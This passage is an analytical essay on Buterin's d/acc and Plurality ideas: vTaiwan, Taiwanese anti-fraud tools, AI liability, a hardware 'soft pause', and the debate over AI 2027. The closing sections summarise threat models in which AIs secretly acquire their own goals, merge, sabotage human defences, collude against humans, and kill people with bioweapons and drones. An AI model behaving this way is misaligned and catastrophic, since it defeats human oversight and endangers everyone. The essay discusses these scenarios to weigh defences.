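That was the verdict of Jason Hsu, who helped create vTaiwan and later sat in parliament for the opposition. The government did not have to use the process or follow its results. Kao, g0v's co-founder, warned that if officials ignored the recommendations, people might see the exercise as "openwashing", a pretence of transparency. Kao also thought the government should have tried vTaiwan on pensions and labour reform, which matter to more people than the digital economy does. Hsu later said the government had not used the platform for any major decision since 2018.

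*vTaiwan*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, describes a process that a government unit runs and in which the relevant agencies must take part. This is hard to reconcile with the Bertelsmann Stiftung's finding that the government could refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan, or with MIT Technology Review's report that g0v ran the process.

Weyl and Tang concede much of the criticism. They describe vTaiwan as a deliberately experimental process for committed participants, and attribute its decline to the pandemic, the heavy demands on volunteers, its narrow range of topics and the fact that the government had no duty to respond. The pandemic cannot explain the decline in official use, which began in 2018. The lack of a duty to respond is a better explanation, and the government's own platform, Join, partly fixed that problem.

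When a petition on Join gets 5,000 supporters, the relevant agencies must give a reasoned reply. A group of businesswomen gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks for a proposal to make menstrual cups easier to get, and the authorities approved it in 2017. Only 289 of the 13,853 proposals made by June 2022, about 2%, reached the threshold. Join has reached roughly half the population over its lifetime, according to *Plurality*. It is Taiwan's most widely used tool, but it involves much less discussion than vTaiwan and so is a weaker example of the consensus-finding that interests Buterin.

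vTaiwan itself is now small. In 2025 it had five to seven active volunteers, no direct government support and about 50 participants at a typical event, most of them well-educated people between 20 and 40. Its coordinator, Peter Cui, told People Powered that the group had no figures on how many policies it had shaped. Cui's case for continuing is that work from below can still influence policy indirectly, and that vTaiwan can serve as a laboratory for others. Three people attended the online meeting recorded in g0v's *20260318 小松* (2026), where the projects under way included a new website and work on AI governance with TWNIC, the body that manages Taiwan's internet domain names.

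The group discusses AI and also uses it as a tool. The volunteers use language models to summarise what each Polis cluster believes, and participants vote on whether the summaries are fair. The models have made mistakes that a local reader would notice. When the volunteers used AI to soften the wording of opinions about fraud, it wrote "basic labor of the fraud gangsters" in place of a Mandarin word that can mean either an ordinary driver or someone who withdraws money for fraudsters.

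In March 2025 vTaiwan presented its findings on AI to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission. Cui says some of them appeared in the commission's recommendations for the AI Basic Act. The act took effect in January 2026, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*. Even if the final law reflects the findings, this is much weaker influence than a minister's promise to adopt every point of consensus.

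### Message Checker and the choice of filters

Buterin's remaining Taiwanese example concerns fraud. In 2024 Google announced an Android feature that would listen to calls and warn users about likely scams, analysing the calls entirely on the phone. Buterin thought it was exactly the kind of technology that d/acc called for. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, saw it as a step towards more oppressive scanning, and Buterin found her objection hard to dismiss.

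Weyl's preferred alternative is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that analyses incoming message notifications. Users can separately switch on or off its filters for web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. If the operator added a filter that treated some political opinion as dangerous, users could turn it off and keep their protection against scams. Buterin calls this "granular freedom of exit". However, one company makes all the filters, and he would prefer phones to offer an open market in filters from many businesses and non-profit groups.

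Buterin presents the app as a design and offers no evidence that it prevents fraud. *Plurality* gives a better-supported Taiwanese example, Cofacts, a g0v offshoot whose volunteers answer questions about suspicious messages. The book cites research that found such systems respond to rumours faster than professional fact-checkers and just as accurately. Letting users choose their filters also has a drawback that Buterin does not discuss, since people who believe a rumour may be the most likely to turn off the rumour filter.

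Taiwan's government has gone beyond optional filters. In 2024 it texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what should be done about fraudulent deepfake advertisements, then chose 447 people, statistically similar to the population, to deliberate. Tang reports that the government adopted ideas that more than 85% of them supported, including checks on customers' identities, joint liability, and slower connections for foreign platforms that broke the liability rules. Tang also reports that such advertisements fell by more than 90% in 2025, though without a comparison it is hard to know how much of the fall the rules caused. The rules bind platforms whether or not anyone opts in, so they are less voluntary than Message Checker and probably more useful to people who would never install it.

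### Between technocracy and libertarianism

These examples support a larger political argument, in which Weyl divides this century's ideologies into three. Under technocracy, AI and a small elite produce abundance and give everyone enough to live on, but everyone else has little say. Libertarianism relies on property, contracts and ambitious founders, and protects people mainly by letting them leave. Plurality would use technology to let far more people take part in decisions. Weyl thinks technocracy risks authoritarianism, libertarianism risks conflict, and old-fashioned democracy risks stagnating and losing out to both.

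The categories are so broad that technocracy includes both the Chinese Communist Party and Sam Altman's support for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that a democracy could vote for. The categories are more useful for explaining Weyl and Tang's view that both rivals neglect the ties between people.

The book draws on the sociologist Georg Simmel. People in a village spend most of their lives among the same kin, while a person in a city may work with one group, worship with another and support a sports team with a third. Few others share the same combination, so people come to feel unique. On this account, individuality comes from belonging to many groups, and institutions that treat people only as separate individuals or only as one collective don't reflect how they live.

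A government that repeatedly checks people's fingerprints or irises to prove their identity can track them across services, but if a system scans people only once, they can sell their accounts. Weyl and Tang would instead rely on the many people and institutions that already know someone. A school, a doctor or old friends could each confirm a person's age, and any three of five chosen friends could restore a lost password. Buterin thinks this approach works well for recovering an account, because whoever trusts the wrong friends bears most of the consequences. Voting is harder, since a whole community has to agree on who its members are.

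To offset the advantage of blocs, the book proposes "degressive proportionality", under which N votes shaped by the same influences count as only √N. A bloc ten times as large as another would therefore have about 3.2 times its weight. Buterin compares this to countries where one legislative chamber is apportioned by population and another gives each state equal weight. It is hard to tell which voters are independent, because blocs have a strong incentive to pretend that their members are. Buterin attempts to solve this problem with pairwise voting.

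### Buterin's reservations

Buterin likes these mechanisms more than what he calls "the Plurality vibe", which seems to him to combine quite different ideas. Someone can believe that voting systems should account for social ties without believing that society needs more healthy connections, or use pairwise funding to build a better United Nations and still think that great art comes from a single author. He attributes some of the inconsistency to the book's many contributors, and he notes that nineteenth-century liberalism also joined democracy to markets, though not every liberal wanted both.

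He also finds the book's ambitions too small. Weyl and Tang hope to raise economic output by 10% and lengthen lives by two decades. Buterin wants a future "10000x better than the present", perhaps including planetary-scale climate engineering. Such rapid progress could threaten pluralism, because a small lead can turn into dominance when growth keeps accelerating. He proposes funding public goods democratically and giving anyone who builds something very powerful only partial ownership of it. This would spread the gains, but he does not explain who would enforce it against the group that was pulling ahead.

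Another gap is that the book says little about some ideas being better than others. It focuses on the benefits of combining many perspectives, while Buterin also wants institutions that reward people for being right. He suggests prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and lose money when they are wrong. These are open to everyone but ignore social ties, since a million dollars from one person counts the same as that total from a million people. Giving each person a subsidy to bet with would bring these markets closer to Plurality. Even so, they can't be expected to settle disputes like the one over Uber, which concerned what was fair as well as what would happen.

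Buterin's most serious doubt about Plurality is that it can support opposite conclusions. Because it values groups that bring something different from the dominant ones, it could welcome billionaires as a source of variety in a world of similar nation-states, or active states in a world run by similar billionaires. He expects readers to choose according to what they already think of each. A philosophy that leaves such a large question to prior sympathies cannot replace a political outlook, and Buterin recommends Plurality as a complement to other frameworks, useful mainly for improving particular mechanisms. He is keenest to try it in social media, blockchain communities and local government, and does not list national lawmaking, which vTaiwan attempted.

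## Responses, and the problem of superintelligent AI

Community Notes, Polis and Taiwan's scam filters are all built on the assumption that people will keep making decisions. Near the end of the 2023 essay, Buterin turns to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, which could take over those decisions. He admits that his four areas of defence do not yet deal with it. He considers putting one body in charge of superintelligence, letting many AIs keep each other in check, and joining human minds to machines. He prefers the last option.

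### One AI or many

Some people who fear superintelligence want a single international consortium to build it. Buterin expects a successful consortium to become a small world government. Others hope for a "pivotal act", in which an AI changes the world once to make attack harder and then stops. Buterin's main objection is that people don't trust anyone with the power to build such an AI.

His evidence comes from nine online polls. He asked people whether they would rather see a single company, government or multinational body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or see everyone wait ten years. Most respondents chose the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

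Buterin concedes that each poll was small but thinks the uniform results make up for it. Uniform results make a fluke less likely, but they can't correct a bias that all nine polls share. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so one would expect them to oppose central control. The polls also didn't include open competition as an option, so they don't show how many people would choose a delay over it.

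Supporters of "polytheistic AI" want open competition, in the hope that if many companies and countries have AIs of similar strength, none will be able to dominate. Buterin doubts that the balance would last, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. A single program, Prysm, once made up more than 70% of the network's validating software, and its share fell below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. He argues that once AIs are more powerful than humans, nobody will be able to restore the balance.

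He gave a mathematical reason in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers and produces a podcast. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose an AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, x. Then

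x(t) = x₀ / (1 − k·x₀·t)

where x₀ is its starting capability, t is time and k sets the overall speed. Let the leader start at 1.1 and its rival at 1, with k = 1. At t = 0.9 the rival has reached 10 and the leader 110. Under ordinary exponential growth, the leader would have been at 11 when the rival reached 10.

Nielsen also doubts that several powers would stay in balance, because information industries often have one big winner. But the example depends on growth that keeps speeding up, and some early readers of the essay expected diminishing returns instead. In that case, people with weaker AI but far more computers and weapons could still contain a stronger, hostile one.

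### Joining people and machines

Even a stable balance among AIs would not satisfy Buterin, because he thinks humans would end up as their pets. He compares a person commanding a superintelligence to an eight-year-old who legally owns an adult. The adult could probably talk the child into signing a release. Nielsen replies that chess computers have long been much better than people, yet people still run the world championship. That example is reassuring partly because chess organisers can keep machines out of the contest, whereas companies and armies can't count on their rivals to refrain from using them.

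Buterin's preferred route begins with tools that keep a person involved, such as image editors in which an artist and an AI revise a picture together. Brain-computer interfaces would later shorten each exchange from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually people might copy their minds onto computers. He wants open-source developers who care about security to lead this work, since the devices would read and write people's thoughts. He also argues that an AI is less likely to act against human values if people give feedback at every step of its decisions.

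Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, called this a false hope. He thinks a human brain would slow an AI down, much as putting a bird inside the fastest machine for flying from New York to London would not help it. Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify, while intelligence includes the politics and deception that humans evolved for. Today's AIs also learn from what humans have written. But he accepted that competition might eventually favour minds that are less and less human. This concession is serious because competition was also his reason for expecting that humans could not stay in charge of separate AIs.

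Nielsen worries about who would make the tools. Almost anyone is allowed to change an open-source browser, but very few people have the skill or time. The more people depend on technology, the more they depend on its makers, and this dependence would be greater with an implant than with a browser.

### Praise from both sides

Wiblin said the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account devoted to warnings about AI killing everyone had shared approvingly. Buterin said this was because he had taken two fears seriously, extinction and a totalitarian world government. Wiblin suggested a more cynical explanation, that both camps liked the essay because Buterin hadn't said which consideration should decide policy. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could do more good by influencing what people choose to build. This is a reasonable division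 of labour, but his reply left open whether anyone should slow AI down.

The essay also led the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for companies working on defensive technology. According to 80,000 Hours, participants receive living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for co-founders and ideas, and the incubator gets an option to invest $250,000. It then spends another 12 weeks preparing them to raise money. Entrepreneur First's co-founder Matt Clifford, who had helped lead the first international AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world.

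The incubator calls its programme "def/acc", which refers to defence but not decentralization. Investors also need companies that can earn money, so this kind of funding doesn't easily reach the public goods that Nielsen worried about. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin agrees that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models, and he notes that the leading projects in vaccines and brain-computer interfaces are proprietary.

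His latest answer is a method called deep funding. Jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. He thinks people can judge this better than they can judge a project's value to humanity. In a study he cites, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Each juror answers a small sample of questions, competing AI models estimate the rest, and the system gives most weight to the combination of models that best matches the jurors. Deep funding could divide money more sensibly than a popularity contest would, but someone still has to provide the money.

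Several early readers doubted that such a long essay, with so many causes, could unite anyone. Buterin had invited libertarians, public health advocates and e/acc supporters to see d/acc as compatible with what they already believed, which makes the name easy to adopt. He told Wiblin that when he recommends something to Ethereum developers, they change about 10% of what they do and relabel the other 90% as his vision. Some people have since adopted the d/acc label while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". In response to the doubts about unity, Buterin points to a day of talks at Devcon, an Ethereum conference, where people from very different fields took a real interest in each other's work. But those people had all chosen to come, and it would be harder to persuade a company to give up a profitable product because it favours attack.

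### Whether defences would be ready

People had years to respond to London's smog and the damage to the ozone layer. Early critics of the essay objected that they might not get a second try against a hostile superintelligence. Buterin had made much the same point, writing that such an AI could leave no survivors. Defences would therefore have to be in place before the first attack, and his account of Covid gives little reason to expect that. He told Wiblin that work on better vaccines had stalled and that hardly anyone was installing air filters on a large scale, although such measures required no coercion and would take perhaps $5 billion of public money at most.

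A single field that favours attack could also undo progress in the others. Nielsen calls the extreme case a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could destroy civilization and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he thinks the only workable protection may be never to discover them, and d/acc includes no plan for that.

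Wiblin suggested that the weak point might be the human body and mind, since programmers can fix a flaw that an AI finds in software but can't rewrite a person. Some of the essay's readers similarly argued that manipulating people is easier for an AI than learning to protect them from manipulation. Buterin's answer is to put protective software between people and the world. Some cryptocurrency wallets already do this by simulating a payment and warning users about unfamiliar recipients. He was less sure about biology. Clean air would help against any airborne disease, but he could not say how people would defend themselves against advanced nanotechnology.

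The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that his programme might work if it had fifty years, but superintelligence could arrive in five. In the 2024 interview he said that he thought both timelines were possible, and that with long-term projects people at least know what a delay would be for. He put the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction at 8% or 9%, slightly below his earlier 10%, partly because AI had seemed to improve less in the year to March 2024 than in the year before, though a burst of progress could quickly reverse that. By January 2025 he accepted that speeding up defence might not be enough, and he set out what he would support if dangerous AI were about five years away.

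### Who should pay for harm

In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin begins his discussion of regulation with the flaws of SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for AI models costing more than $100 million to train. He did not share the common fear that it would harm open-source developers. He thought the larger problem was that it was tailored too closely to the technology of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also expected governments to exempt their armed forces from such rules, though he considers militaries the most likely to cause a disaster.

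Legal liability is more flexible because it can address harm without anyone having to predict which technology will cause it. Buterin would hold users responsible first, since they decide what to do with an AI. This would give them a reason to prefer tools that keep checking what the user wants over AIs that act on their own. But many users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also accept liability for deployers, who offer AI as a service, and for developers, who build it. He thinks companies that keep control of their products should also accept the duties that come with that control.

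Buterin also proposes a less familiar form of liability, for the owners of any equipment that a hostile AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. A laboratory or data centre would then have a financial reason to secure its machines, which suits d/acc because many separate owners would strengthen their own defences. But the rule could also ruin a small hospital attacked by an AI far too capable for it to stop, and Buterin warns against spreading liability so widely that small innovators fear lawsuits.

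A more basic problem with liability is that victims have to survive to sue, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Lawsuits over smaller failures can encourage care, but the threat of being sued is a weak deterrent for someone who believes they are about to win a race for superintelligence. Buterin also recognises that liability does not restrain armies.

### The soft pause

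If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. He expects that people working with wartime urgency could achieve as much in a year as in a century of complacency.

Manufacturers would put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware. The hardware would need weekly digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, the machines would stop. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not keep a favoured company's or army's machines running while shutting down everyone else's. Consumer computers would be exempt, and inspectors could check industrial hardware at random.

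The scheme is decentralized in that none of the three bodies could direct anyone's AI or give itself an advantage, so it avoids the monopoly that Buterin feared in 2023. He contrasts it with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should win a decisive lead and then force limits on China. But the scheme still gives each body the power to stop most of the world's AI by itself, and a body could threaten to do so to get its way on something else. Making the signatures apply to everyone removes the temptation to grant exemptions, but not the temptation to make such threats. In 2024 Buterin had warned Wiblin that factions would try to seize any system for enforcing a pause once it existed.

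The scheme also can't stop hardware made before the chips were required, or hardware that a government secretly makes without them. A pause would switch off large computers that defenders were using to find software flaws or design vaccines. Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary measures, since a laptop will probably match today's supercomputers within about five years. Defensive technology would have to be ready by then.

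### The argument over AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which companies develop superhuman AI within a few years. In one ending, the leading AIs have secretly acquired goals of their own. They merge into a system called Consensus-1, which releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and uses drones to kill the survivors. Responding in July, Buterin accepted the fast timeline for the sake of argument but questioned whether the AI would win so easily. In the same scenario, people cure cancer and ageing by 2029, and he found it inconsistent to suppose that AI would transform medicine and industry while everyone's defences stayed roughly the same.

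Buterin estimates that better air could cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give 18, enough to reduce the number of people each patient infects from 18 to one. But the calculation assumes that these measures cover nearly everyone. If only half of transmission happened in places with better air, the first factor would fall from 4 to 1.6 and each patient would still infect 2.5 others. Buterin argues that an AI already in a comfortable position might not attack if it had a good chance of partly failing, though he doesn't promise that humans would win a war with it.

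Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the text on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, and replied point by point. He agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario, and that slower progress would leave more time for defence. His main objection was about who would build the defences. The scenario does not cover what happens to smaller competitors, but he imagines the leading companies absorbing, joining with or crushing them during 2028. Almost all new technology would then come from the AIs of one American company and one Chinese company, and those AIs could neglect any project that would obstruct their plans. A country would also need more than a secure power grid, because Consensus-1 has an army of robots. Another commenter, Abram Demski, added that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that humans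 had prepared for.

Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He argued that installing physical infrastructure takes years, so a rival AI six months behind might still be useful. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead would probably be decisive. Davidson also proposed asking human experts for their own list of promising defences and checking whether the AI had left any out. Kokotajlo doubted that the American company's staff would recognise sabotage, since experts disagree about priorities anyway. Lukas Finnveden suggested that several untrustworthy AIs might work together against humans and divide the gains.

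Buterin's case therefore needs at least one capable AI that people can trust and that is close behind the leader. He says that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. This means relying on a balance among many AIs, which he called unstable in 2023. He now thinks policy can influence that balance, by spreading AI more widely and by agreeing on limits to the most advanced hardware. His position is consistent, but it makes d/acc depend on slowing the leaders and making AI trustworthy. Kokotajlo challenged him to write his own scenario showing step by step how the defences would be built, which would be a good test of whether those conditions could be met in time.

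### Can cyber-defence keep pace?

Buterin is most confident about computer security. Attackers may have the advantage at first if they alone have an AI that is very good at finding bugs. Once everyone has one, he expects developers to run it on their code before release and fix whatever it finds. He also hopes for wider use of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. In his July 2025 response, he supports this outlook with a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but the figures come from a survey compiled by an AI research tool and are weak evidence for a forecast about superintelligent attackers.

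The argument is strongest for new software whose makers check it carefully. It is weaker for old machines that nobody updates, because a repair protects only the people who install it, and an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw it fixes. Even if software eventually favours the defender, attackers could do great damage during the years when flaws are easy to find and old systems are slow to replace. Those years might be enough for a superintelligence that needs to succeed only once.

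Faster programming adds to the problem by producing more code to protect. Buterin reported an experiment in which AI prototyped Ethereum's plans up to 2030 within weeks, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin says AI vibe coding prototyped the 2030 Ethereum plan*. He attached "massive caveats" and urged developers to spend the time they saved on testing, formal verification and building several independent versions. This is sensible advice for Ethereum, whose users have a lot of money at stake. In 2025, he had predicted that makers of less critical software would mostly use the savings to add features.

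His other recent statements continue to favour steering AI over simply speeding it up. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025), he said in August 2025 that humanity was not good enough at aligning its values for superintelligence to benefit everyone. In a 2026 post quoted by HODL FM, he rejected the idea of a race to build human-level AI and called for "choosing a positive direction". In April 2026, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he debated whether anyone can or should steer AI with Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the computing company Extropic and the man behind the Beff Jezos account. A month later, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom.
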